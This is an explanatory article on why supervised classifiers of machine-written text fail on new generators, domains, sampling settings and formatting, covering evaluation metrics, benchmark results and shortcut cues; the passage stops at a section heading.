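# Why supervised machine-text classifiers fail on unseen generators and domains, and how few-shot adaptation helps

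## What a machine-text classifier is and what counts as unseen

A machine-text classifier is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. To build a supervised classifier, developers collect texts they know to be human-written or machine-written, label them, and train a neural network on these examples to tell the two apart. Teachers want these tools to check coursework, and journals and conferences want them to check submitted papers and peer reviews. *Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022), a survey of how people might abuse language models, also lists fake product reviews, disinformation and phishing.

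A supervised classifier is often almost perfect on text like its training examples but can fail almost completely on text from a newer language model. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) paired 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT with rewrites by 23 versions of language models, and set every detector to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they had to judge caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the rewrites by the company's newer Muse-Glimmer.

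A text's generator is the language model that produced it, and its domain is the kind of writing it belongs to, such as news or student essays.

### The standard design

Most supervised classifiers are built using the same basic method, which *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests. Developers usually start with human writing from before 2022, when few people used language models, and have a generator rewrite each piece. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes these rewrites, called synthetic mirrors, as standard practice. Because a mirror matches its original in topic and length, the classifier cannot distinguish human from machine text by topic alone.

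The texts then go through a pretrained encoder, typically RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into numbers rather than generating text. RoBERTa splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a special marker at the front, and computes a list of numbers for each token that depends on all the other tokens. The marker's list serves as the embedding of the whole text. It has 768 numbers in the smaller version of RoBERTa, which has 125 million weights. Shen and colleagues use only the first 512 tokens of each text, so an essay that is machine-written only after that point could pass as human-written.

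A single linear layer on top computes two weighted sums of the embedding, h for "human" and m for "machine". The score, p = e^m / (e^h + e^m), is the estimated probability that a machine wrote the text.

Training lowers cross-entropy, which for one text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A machine text with a score of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of about 0.1, and one with a score of 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 4.6, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. After each batch of texts, the training program shifts all the weights, RoBERTa's as well as the linear layer's, slightly in the direction that reduces cross-entropy. Continuing to train a pretrained model on labelled examples in this way is called fine-tuning. Cross-entropy measures only how well the classifier predicts the labels, so learning any regularity that separates the human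 and machine training texts lowers it, whether or not the next generator's text shows the same regularity.

Someone must pick a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. Nakajima and Mizuno ran each trained detector on human-written abstracts not used in its training, and set the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it.

This recipe is hard to beat on text like its training data. Shen and colleagues tried it on a benchmark of peer reviews, at a threshold that wrongly flags one human review in a thousand. It caught practically every review by GPT-4o, while Anchor, the specialised detector that came with the benchmark, caught 63.5%. Anchor has no trainable weights, only thresholds, so much of that gap may come from training on the right data.

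### From Grover to the ChatGPT classifier

This method dates from 2019, when Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, and turned it into a detector (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*). They put a marker at the end of each article, fed the model's internal state at that point to a linear layer, and trained with cross-entropy. Trained on 5,000 Grover articles, the detector reached 92% accuracy on Grover's output, compared with 73% for the best existing alternatives. They concluded that a generator is itself the best defence against the text it produces.

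OpenAI's researchers disagreed within months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), their report on GPT-2. They found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa detected generated text better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size, and identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI published that classifier, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

Its successor, which OpenAI released in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, did worse. OpenAI had trained it on text from many generators, its own and other companies'. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that, on a test set of hard cases, the classifier caught 26% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At these rates, if one text in ten were machine-written, about three in four flagged texts would be human-written. OpenAI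 also warned that the classifier was sometimes "extremely confident in a wrong prediction" on inputs very different from its training texts. The company withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### Untrained detectors, and two meanings of "zero-shot"

An untrained detector uses no labelled examples and instead scores a text by the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to its tokens, because generators pick likely words more consistently than people do. Raw probability misleads when the prompt was odd. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a GPT-4 text about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, which was improbable enough to pass for human. The paper's detector, Binoculars, therefore divides the text's log-perplexity (the average negative log probability per token) by its cross-perplexity, which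 measures how improbable one model's predictions for the same text are under another model. A strange topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low for machine text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar correction. It draws alternative tokens at every position, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their log probabilities, and scores the text x as (log p(x) − μ) / σ, which is around 3 for machine text and near 0 for human text. Neither method needs retraining when a new generator appears, though both can miss most of its output.

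Researchers call such detectors "zero-shot". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* already uses the term this way, for a pretrained generator with no further training. But researchers also use it for a trained classifier applied unchanged to a generator or domain it never trained on. Shen and colleagues use it in both senses. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) list OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier, which was trained on thousands of labelled texts, under "Zero-Shot Methods" beside simple probability scores that were trained on none. Hans and colleagues define the term as using no training examples from the generator in question, which, read literally, would cover both kinds of detector.

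A poor "zero-shot" result may come from a detector that relies on a weak probability score without any training, or from a good classifier tested on generators or domains absent from its training data. "Untrained detector" is a clearer name for the first case, and "unadapted transfer" for the second.

### False positives, AUROC and why they disagree

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly labels machine. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that it catches. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts through a detector and gets these invented scores:

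| Score | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.99 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 40 | 900 |
| below 0.90 | 950 | 50 |

With the threshold at 0.90, the detector flags 50 of 1,000 human texts (an FPR of 5%) and 950 of 1,000 machine texts (a TPR of 95%). A university that cannot accept falsely accusing one honest student in twenty raises the threshold to 0.99. This reduces the FPR to 1% but also reduces the TPR to 5%, so the detector's TPR at 1% FPR is 5%.

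AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, and it equals the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For the table above, with texts in random order inside each band, it is about 0.95. Despite this high score, the detector is useless to the university, because the 50 high-scoring human texts enter only one in twenty of the comparisons that make up AUROC, while the ten highest-scoring human texts alone determine the threshold at 1% FPR.

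Partial AUROC is a compromise that measures the area under the curve only up to a chosen FPR. Rivera Soto and colleagues stop at 1% and rescale the result so that guessing again scores 0.5. The invented detector scores 0.51 on that scale.

Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but a low TPR at a low FPR. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on MIRAGE, a benchmark with five domains, and tested it on FAID, a benchmark of academic writing. Its AUROC was 0.920, but its TPR at 1% FPR was 4.2%. Another of their classifiers, trained on a different benchmark and tested on peer reviews, had a similar AUROC of 0.931 but a TPR of 52.9% at the same FPR. Hans and colleagues likewise found that AUROC often does not correlate with TPR at FPRs below 1%. A tool used to accuse people should therefore be judged by its TPR at a low FPR. Even this measure can overstate performance, because testers usually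 set the threshold on human texts from the source they are testing. A detector in use keeps its old threshold, which may flag far more than 1% of human writing from a new source.

### What can be unseen

A distribution shift is any difference between the texts a detector was trained on and the texts it is used on. A new generator is the obvious case, and its effect is hard to predict from its name. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector only on text from a vendor's earlier versions, the true positive rate on the next version stayed above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but collapsed for Muse-Glimmer and for GPT-5 (26.6%).

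In a new domain, both the human-written and the machine-written texts change. Shen and colleagues trained on nine of the ten domains in MAGE, a large mixed benchmark, and tested on the tenth, holding out each domain in turn and keeping the same pool of generators. TPR at 1% FPR averaged 58.8% across the ten tests. It was 86.6% for posts from a Reddit debating forum and 27.4% for one set of news texts.

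Text from a generator the classifier was trained on can still be unseen if it was produced with different sampling settings. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling settings determine how one is chosen. Top-k sampling with k = 40 allows only the 40 most likely tokens, while sampling at temperature 1 without such a cutoff allows any token. OpenAI's researchers trained RoBERTa on top-k text from GPT-2 and got about 99% accuracy on other top-k text from GPT-2, but only about 50% on its temperature-1 text, which is no better than chance. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) ran a similar test in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, using a newer generator, Llama-3.2-3B, and 37 settings. Classifiers trained on text from top-p sampling, which also cuts off unlikely tokens, scored 93% on such text but 65% when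 the generator used a repetition penalty. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on each, so a developer who can run the generator can largely fix this problem.

The prompt also affects detection. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 96.0% of machine texts written under an ordinary rewriting prompt, but only 27.0% of those written under a prompt they had optimised to evade it. Ordinary users' prompts will rarely lower detection this much.

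All these changes involve machine text, at least in part, but a detector can also fail when only the human writing differs from its training data. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the BBC articles among the human test texts with news from another collection, the average accuracy of their mixture-trained classifier fell to 72%. Human writing also changes over time. Ren and colleagues fitted an existing word-frequency method, which estimates how much of a collection is machine-written, on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020. It estimated that 15.1% of sentences were machine-written, when the true share must have been close to zero. Like a RoBERTa classifier, the method relies on human writing staying as it was in the training data.

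### Few-shot adaptation and the support sample

Few-shot adaptation means adjusting a detector to a new generator or domain with a small set of labelled texts, called the support sample, which ranges from a handful to about a hundred. Rivera Soto and colleagues contrast this with ordinary supervised training, which needs hundreds of examples and preferably thousands. They give the example of an instructor who notices a few assignments with telltale machine errors and uses them to search the rest, or who prompts a language model for examples before term begins.

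In their version, the support sample contains only machine text from one generator. Shen and colleagues instead use ten human and ten machine texts from the new domain. Anyone with access to a new generator can produce machine examples in minutes, but Ren and colleagues point out that getting recent writing that is certainly human may require paying writers and making sure they don't use a language model.

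A support sample is too small to train a classifier from scratch, as early experiments with Grover showed. When Zellers and colleagues trained on 16 to 256 articles from their largest generator and no other machine text, accuracy stayed around 50%. Filling the rest of the training set with articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%. A few-shot method therefore has to start from a model already trained on other data, whether a model of writing style, a classifier for older generators or a general-purpose encoder, and use the support sample to adapt it to the new source.

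## How to test a detector on unseen generators and domains

Before adapting a detector to a new source, a developer needs to know how much performance the detector loses there and whether the generator or the domain causes the loss. The usual method is to train the detector on all sources but one, then test it on the one left out.

### The procedure

The developer first gets a baseline score by splitting the labelled texts at random, training the detector on one part and testing it on the other. The developer then runs four harder tests and compares each result with the baseline.

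1. Hold out one generator. Remove all its texts from training, then test on them together with human texts from the familiar domains. Models from one vendor often write alike, so it is safer to remove the whole family. Repeat for each family.
2. Hold out one domain. Remove its human and machine texts from training, but keep every generator. Repeat for each domain.
3. Hold out a generator and a domain together.
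4. Test the unchanged detector on a benchmark that other people built.

Holding out only a generator or only a domain shows where a drop in performance comes from. Testing on another benchmark is closer to real use, but its human texts, prompts and file formats all differ from the training data, so a poor score could have many causes. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) takes the first approach strictly. It trains a detector on text from one prompt, one generator and one dataset, then changes only one of these at a time.

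Later studies took many of their tests from *MAGE* (2023), which introduced the benchmark of that name. It collected human texts from ten sources and generated counterparts with 27 models from seven families. It then trained Longformer, an encoder similar to RoBERTa that reads up to 4,096 tokens, several times, holding out one model family or one domain each time. To test an unseen generator and unseen domains together, it took news, dialogues, scientific answers and film reviews from four new sources and generated the machine texts with GPT-4, then a new model.

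| What was unseen | Human texts labelled correctly | Machine texts labelled correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.8% | 98.3% | 0.99 |
| One generator family | 83.3% | 89.9% | 0.95 |
| One domain | 38.1% | 98.8% | 0.93 |
| New domains and GPT-4 | 52.5% | 99.1% | 0.94 |

Longformer missed more machine texts when the generator family was unseen, but it classified human texts as before. When the domain was unseen, it still caught nearly all the machine texts but wrongly flagged 62% of the human ones. AUROC is nearly the same in both cases, although in the second case the detector is more likely to wrongly flag a student's own writing.

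Changing both unexpectedly did less harm than changing the domain alone, perhaps because the four new sources were easier than the original ten. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of adding a new generator to a new domain. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by holding out each pairing of MAGE's domains and generator families in turn. Its classifier uses 284 measurable linguistic features, such as vocabulary richness, instead of an encoder. Average recall (the mean of the shares of human and machine texts labelled correctly) was 95.4% when the classifier was trained and tested on the same pairing, and 80.8% when both the domain and the family were missing from training.

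They also repeated MAGE's test on new sources, using only prompts that ask a model to continue a human text, and added text from GPT-5.6-sol. A retrained Longformer's average recall fell from 90.9% on text like its training data to 71.7% on unfamiliar text, so the problem MAGE found in 2023 persists with newer data.

### M4 and the BLOOMz exception

MAGE's classifiers were trained on many sources before being tested on a new one. *M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) trained each detector on only one domain and one generator. A RoBERTa classifier trained on Wikipedia articles by OpenAI's davinci-003 did little better than chance on Reddit answers by the same model. ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot replaced words, reached 87.9% accuracy on the same test. One encoder's failure on a new domain therefore does not prove that detection there is impossible.

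Wang and colleagues then kept the domain fixed and changed the generator. Detectors trained on ChatGPT's text did about as well on text from Cohere, another company's model, and vice versa. But detectors trained on the other generators caught fewer than half of the texts from BLOOMz, an open multilingual model, and detectors trained on BLOOMz did just as badly on the others. The researchers suspect that BLOOMz writes differently because its developers fine-tuned it mainly on data for language-processing tasks.

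BLOOMz was again the exception in a larger follow-up. *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) trained RoBERTa on every generator except the one under test. The classifier correctly labelled 60% of BLOOMz's texts as machine-written, compared with 97% to 100% for each of the other five held-out generators. A developer who had held out only GPT-4 would have seen 100% recall and concluded that the detector worked on new generators.

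### Controls, and what goes wrong without them

The accuracy figures from M4GT-Bench look much worse than those recall figures. Accuracy fell from 99.3% in the in-distribution test to between 78% and 83% on the five easier held-out generators. The reported precision and recall imply that the detector wrongly flagged 34% to 42% of human texts in the held-out tests, against about 1% in the in-distribution test. Leaving one generator out of training is unlikely to cause that increase on its own. The test sets contained human texts that Wang and colleagues had added to the older M4 collection and cleaned separately, so the human writing had probably changed as well as the generator. To measure the effect of a new generator alone, a tester should take the human texts from the same source as those in the in-distribution test and clean them the same way.

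Some tests include no human texts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) measures how many of 2,038 texts from DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro its classifiers miss. This count is useful, but a detector that labelled every text "machine" would get a perfect score.

Text length needs to match between human and machine texts, and between the test sets being compared. If machine texts are longer than human ones, a classifier can score well on the generators it was trained on by learning length, and will fail when a new generator writes shorter texts. Length also affects how hard a text is to classify. When Wang and colleagues cut arXiv abstracts to 125 characters for M4, the accuracy of a multilingual version of RoBERTa fell from 99.0% to 94.5%, though the domain and generator stayed the same. A tester who moves from long essays to short reviews may mistake this loss for a domain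 effect.

Formatting is another shortcut. The human texts in M4GT-Bench contained runs of commas from WikiHow, reference numbers from Wikipedia and line breaks left over from converting PDF files. A classifier can learn these marks and score very well until it is tested on human text from a cleaner source. Volunteers who tried to identify the source of texts in M4GT-Bench also relied on formatting, taking opening blank lines as a sign of human writing. For the Chinese benchmark *C-ReD*, Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) strip headings, bullet points and other formatting and turn each text into a single paragraph. They also ask the generators for texts in the same length range as the human ones. A detector trained on such text needs its input cleaned in the same way when it is used.

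Training and test texts should not share source documents. MAGE's generators often received the first 30 words of a human text to continue, so one human opening can appear in many machine texts. If these texts are split between training and test, a classifier may recognise the document without learning anything about who wrote it. Peer reviews have the same problem, because several reviews discuss the same paper. Shen and colleagues therefore kept all reviews of a paper on the same side of the split. When they pooled benchmarks for training, they also removed any training text that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text.

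The last control is a baseline classifier fine-tuned on the same data as the new detector, so that readers can tell a better method from better training data. Papers that present a new detector often compare it with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 classifier without retraining that classifier. On the MIRAGE benchmark, it has an AUROC of 0.510, and MIRAGE's own detector, DetectAnyLLM, has 0.934. But when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa of the same size on the same 500 pairs of texts, it also scored 0.934, and a larger RoBERTa scored 0.963.

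### Moving to a whole other benchmark

Shen and colleagues trained that plain RoBERTa classifier separately on four benchmarks, then tested each trained version on all four. The IntelLabs collection of conference peer reviews, mentioned earlier, has five generators. MAGE covers ten domains. FAID holds student theses and paper abstracts, with machine text from four families of generators. MIRAGE covers five domains and 17 generators, but its training set has only 500 human texts and GPT-3.5's polished versions of them. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the TPR at 1% FPR. The last row is OpenAI's 2019 classifier without retraining.

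| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |
| GPT-2 text (OpenAI) | 0.605 / 11.3% | 0.725 / 19.7% | 0.459 / 1.1% | 0.511 / 2.9% |

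The classifiers caught 78% to almost 100% of machine texts from the datasets they were trained on, but nine of the twelve results on other datasets were below 40%. The MAGE classifier caught 80.1% of machine texts on MAGE and 3.8% on FAID. Shen and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences between results mean little, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

A detector's performance depends heavily on the dataset it is tested on. All three classifiers from elsewhere caught more than half of the machine-written peer reviews, but none caught more than 12% of the machine texts in MAGE. Even OpenAI's old classifier beat them on MAGE, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the dataset's many generators from the GPT-2 era. A benchmark built from older generators' text can therefore favour an older detector.

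A large and varied training set did not guarantee better transfer. The classifier trained on MIRAGE's 1,000 texts did better on peer reviews than the one trained on MAGE's 437,000. Training on three benchmarks and testing on the fourth helped only in some cases. On MIRAGE, the best pooled classifier reached an AUROC of 0.868, up from 0.828 for the best classifier trained on a single other benchmark. On FAID, the best pooled classifier reached 0.828, below the 0.920 from training on MIRAGE alone.

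Benchmarks can also define machine text differently. The "machine" examples in MIRAGE's training set are human texts that GPT-3.5 polished, whereas many of MAGE's are continuations that a model wrote. FAID has a third label for texts that people and models wrote together. Part of the loss in the table may therefore come from these different definitions, and no classifier could avoid that part.

### Confident mistakes on human writing

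To examine a single failure, Shen and colleagues returned to the test that holds out one MAGE domain at a time. The detector's average TPR at 1% FPR on this test was only 58.8%, despite a high average AUROC of 0.934.

They pooled 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts from the ten held-out domains. The classifier gave 99.4% of the texts a score of at most 0.05 (near-certainly human) or at least 0.95 (near-certainly machine), but only 69% of these near-certain verdicts were right. Nearly all of the errors among them came from the 3,019 human texts (60.4%) that scored 0.95 or more.

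AUROC stays high because machine texts usually score even higher than these human texts. But a user who kept a threshold of 0.95 or lower would wrongly flag at least 60% of human texts, so testers should report both the FPR at the old threshold and the TPR at a newly set one.

The scores also undermine a common safeguard, in which an institution acts only on high-confidence scores and sends doubtful cases to a person. Almost no cases in this test had doubtful scores, so very few would have been sent for review.

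Longformer wrongly flagged 62% of human texts in MAGE's version of this test, close to the 60% for RoBERTa. The two encoders differ in design and in how much text they read, so the cause is more likely to be the training data than the choice of encoder. MAGE shows that moving the threshold helps, but this requires labelled texts from the new domain.

### Whether a new domain costs more than a new generator

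FAID allows the cleanest comparison because it tests the same classifier on an unseen domain, on unseen generators and on both. Shen and colleagues measured how accurately it sorted texts into human, machine and mixed. Accuracy was 93.7% on familiar sources and fell by one percentage point, to 92.7%, on academic text from three unseen generators (Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It fell by 21 points, to 72.7%, on essays for IELTS, an English-language exam, written by people or by familiar generators. When both the domain and the generators were unseen, accuracy was 67.7%.

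Other recent tests show the same pattern. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tests detectors trained on HC3, a collection of questions with human and ChatGPT answers. RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 when five unseen open models answered HC3 questions. On ELI5, a set of Reddit questions and answers, a DeBERTa classifier scored between 0.499 and 0.607, whichever model wrote the text. ELECTRA again did better, scoring at least 0.910. For documents that mix human and machine sentences, *SenFlow* (2026) reports an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.868 on unseen generators and 0.811 on unseen domains. The classifier in *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), trained on text from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA, detected every text by Claude and wrongly flagged 3.07% of human texts.

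C-ReD extends the comparison to Chinese. Qing and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on text from seven generators in five domains, leaving out Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Averaged over the domains, the smaller RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.963 on the seven training generators, 0.984 on Claude and 0.932 on Gemini. Claude was easier to detect than the average training generator, so a generator's own style mattered more than whether the detector had trained on it.

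To measure performance on unseen domains, each classifier was trained on one domain and tested on the others. A classifier trained on film reviews, with GPT-4o as the generator, had an AUROC of 1.000 on film reviews but 0.583 on news. A classifier trained on news lost little on film reviews, where it scored 0.984. Training on answers from a question-and-answer site gave at least 0.892 on every other domain. The drop in AUROC on a new domain therefore depends on the training domain as well as the test domain.

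These figures probably exaggerate how much harder unseen domains are than unseen generators. The classifiers in the domain test were trained on only one domain and one generator, while the classifier in the generator test was trained on five domains and seven generators. Length may also explain part of the drop, because the human-written film reviews were 100 to 200 words long, while news articles were up to 800. C-ReD reports AUROC for these tests but no TPR at a low FPR, so its results don't show how many human writers each classifier would wrongly flag.

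Text from a new source can differ from a detector's training data even when it is the same kind of writing. Qing and colleagues trained detectors on C-ReD's questions and answers and tested them on the Chinese ones in M4. The smaller RoBERTa scored 0.817 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.647 on davinci-003's. Both benchmarks have a domain labelled "question answering", but the websites, prompts and generators differ.

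BLOOMz and Muse-Glimmer are exceptions to this pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector failed on Muse-Glimmer without any change of domain. For the feature-based classifier of El Attar and colleagues, F1 fell slightly more on unseen families than on unseen domains, by an average of 11.7 points against 10.3. The drop was 35.4 points for EleutherAI's models, and without them the average for unseen families would be 7.7. Performance on OpenAI's models improved when they were missing from training. A detector trained on many generators performs nearly as well on most new ones, but it can fail on an unusual one. An average over generators hides such failures, so testers should publish the result for every held-out source.

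A new benchmark can also be easy. The classifier that Shen and colleagues trained on MAGE had a TPR at 1% FPR of 89.6% on HC3, higher than its 80.1% on MAGE itself. HC3's machine text all comes from ChatGPT, one of the models in MAGE, and both collections include answers from the same Reddit forum. A tester should check what a source shares with the training data before calling it unseen.

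## Cues that hold only in the training data

Many rules can separate the human and machine texts in a classifier's training data, but only some of them work on other text. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The choice among these predictors is arbitrary because the procedure compares them only by their performance on that source.

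### A toy example with two cues

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on student essays, using two cues: average sentence length, and the number of stock words such as "crucial" and "moreover" per 1,000 words. The classifier then has to judge product reviews. In this invented example, all texts of one kind have the same values:

| Texts | Words per sentence | Stock words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
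| Human essays | 26 | 2 |
| Machine essays | 18 | 8 |
| Human reviews | 14 | 2 |
| Machine reviews | 18 | 8 |

To put the cues on one scale, let L = (22 − words per sentence) / 4 and W = (stock words − 5) / 3. Both are −1 for human essays and +1 for machine essays. In reviews, W is still −1 for human text and +1 for machine text, but L is +1 for machine text and +2 for human text, because people write reviews in short sentences.

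The classifier computes z = aL + bW and turns it into a probability that a machine wrote the text, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Three choices of the weights a and b give these probabilities:

| a (length) | b (words) | Human essays | Machine essays | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | over 0.999 | 0.998 |

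All three classifiers have a cross-entropy of 0.0025 on the essays, so no test on essays, however large, can distinguish them. On reviews, the classifier that uses only word choice is still always right. The classifier with equal weights flags every human review at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUROC is 1.0 because machine reviews score even higher, so a new threshold would correct the errors. The near-certain false positives on MAGE's held-out domains had the same pattern. The classifier that uses only sentence length scores every human review above every machine review, so its AUROC is 0 and no threshold helps.

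Training does not favour the classifier that works on reviews, because L and W are equal on every essay. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes a and b by the same amount, and the difference between them does not change. If the starting weights are small and random, a and b end up nearly equal, and the resulting classifier fails on human reviews. More essays would not change this, but a few correctly labelled human reviews would reveal the error.

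### Missing a rule that exists

Ren and colleagues state the same point formally for machine-text detection. Let H be the distribution of human texts, A the distribution of machine texts available for training, and h(A) the distribution of machine texts after a shift, such as a new model or prompt. If the family of possible classifiers is rich enough, many of them separate H from A perfectly, but not all of those separate H from h(A).

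They assume that at least one classifier separates H from both. Their experiments support this, because detectors trained on text from the right source could almost perfectly tell human from machine text, even from a single sentence. The new text was therefore detectable, but training on the old data had not produced a rule that detected it.

No detector's average recall on human and machine text can exceed (1 + TV) / 2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to the same set of texts. If TV were 0.6, the best possible detector would have an average recall of 80%.

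D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a failure in which the wrong rule scores best on the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate classifier on those images had to use them. In the toy example, the same failure would occur if sentence length separated the essays better than word choice did.

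A developer can tell the two problems apart by training the same classifier with several random seeds and testing each version on text from a new source. If the versions do equally well on familiar text but very differently on the new source, the training procedure is underspecified, and a few labelled texts from that source may be enough to pick a good version. If they all fail in the same way, the training data probably need to change.

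### Cues found in practice, and how to check for them

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of human-written and machine-generated scientific texts. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs and adds up features, on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, that don't depend on which words a text contains.

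On three sets of arXiv abstracts, four formatting features alone distinguished human from machine text with an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.997. The human abstracts still had the line breaks of their source files, while the generator had produced each machine abstract as a single block. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine abstracts, so a search for double spaces classified the texts with 99% accuracy. The line-break cue is reversed in IDMGSP, a collection of whole papers, where 24% of machine-written introductions contained line breaks and no human ones did.

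A cue's presence in the data does not prove that a detector uses it, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy also re-wrapped machine-written abstracts to match the line lengths and spacing of human ones, without changing any words. As a placebo, they re-wrapped the same abstracts to match typical machine formatting. They then ran a public RoBERTa detector, trained on HC3's ChatGPT answers, on both versions. Human formatting lowered its scores by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the placebo did. Beyond the reversals that the placebo caused, it also reversed 42% to 58% of the detector's correct "machine" classifications. On IDMGSP, where human introductions have no line breaks, human formatting raised the scores instead. On arXiv abstracts, the edit barely affected RADAR, a detector trained to withstand paraphrasing.

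Standardising the formatting before training raised macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the human and machine classes) from 0.33 to 0.65 for detectors trained on sets with formatting cues and tested on sets without them. A developer can also look for a wider range of surface cues by training a logistic regression on typography, markdown, formal connectives and leaked prompt text, and comparing its AUROC with that of the full detector, as *SV-Detect* (2026) does.

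To check whether length is such a cue, a developer can measure how well length alone separates the two classes, then test the finished detector on human and machine texts of similar length. *StoryScope* (2026) ran the second test on a detector of machine-written fiction. The human stories in its test set had a median length of 4,973 words, and the machine stories 3,355. On 2,754 stories matched for length, the detector's macro-F1 was still 93.2%, so it was not relying on the difference in length.

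Topic becomes a cue when the human and machine training texts cover different subjects. Synthetic mirrors, which are machine texts generated to match individual human texts, prevent the most obvious differences. A stricter check is to train the detector on some topics and test it on others, keeping the domain and generators the same. A large drop in performance means that the detector depends on the subjects in its training texts.

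Sampling settings can reverse a cue even when the generator stays the same. Dubois and colleagues measured lexical diversity as the average number of tokens before the share of distinct words falls below 72%. Human text averaged 95 tokens. Llama's text averaged 70 with top-p sampling at p = 0.9, making it less varied than human text, but 428 with a mild repetition penalty, making it far more varied. A classifier trained on text sampled at temperatures above 1, which is also unusually varied, was only 52% accurate on top-p text. Developers can check for this cue by generating texts from the same prompts at several settings and reporting the result for each.

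Asking a model to imitate a writer can have a similar effect. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven untrained detectors on imitations of bloggers and of famous writers such as Jane Austen. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary ChatGPT text, but 0.58 when GPT-4o imitated bloggers from examples in its prompt, and 0.09 on passages by a small Qwen model fine-tuned on the famous writers' books. In that last test, it nearly always scored the human passages as more machine-like than the imitations.

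Gao and colleagues looked for the feature that reverses in GPT-2's internal states for each text. They computed the difference between the states for machine and human text, v in ordinary writing and u in imitations, and searched for the direction w that makes the sum of (w·v)(w·u) as negative as possible. A negative product means the feature is higher in machine text in one setting and lower in the other. Across 45 sets of texts, the difference between human and machine text along this direction correlated with the AUROC of six of the seven detectors, with rank correlations stronger than 0.77. The researchers link the feature to text diversity, which is usually higher in human writing but can be higher in imitations.

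To check for prompt effects in general, the developer keeps the generator and the human texts fixed and changes only the prompt.

### A systematic search for the cue

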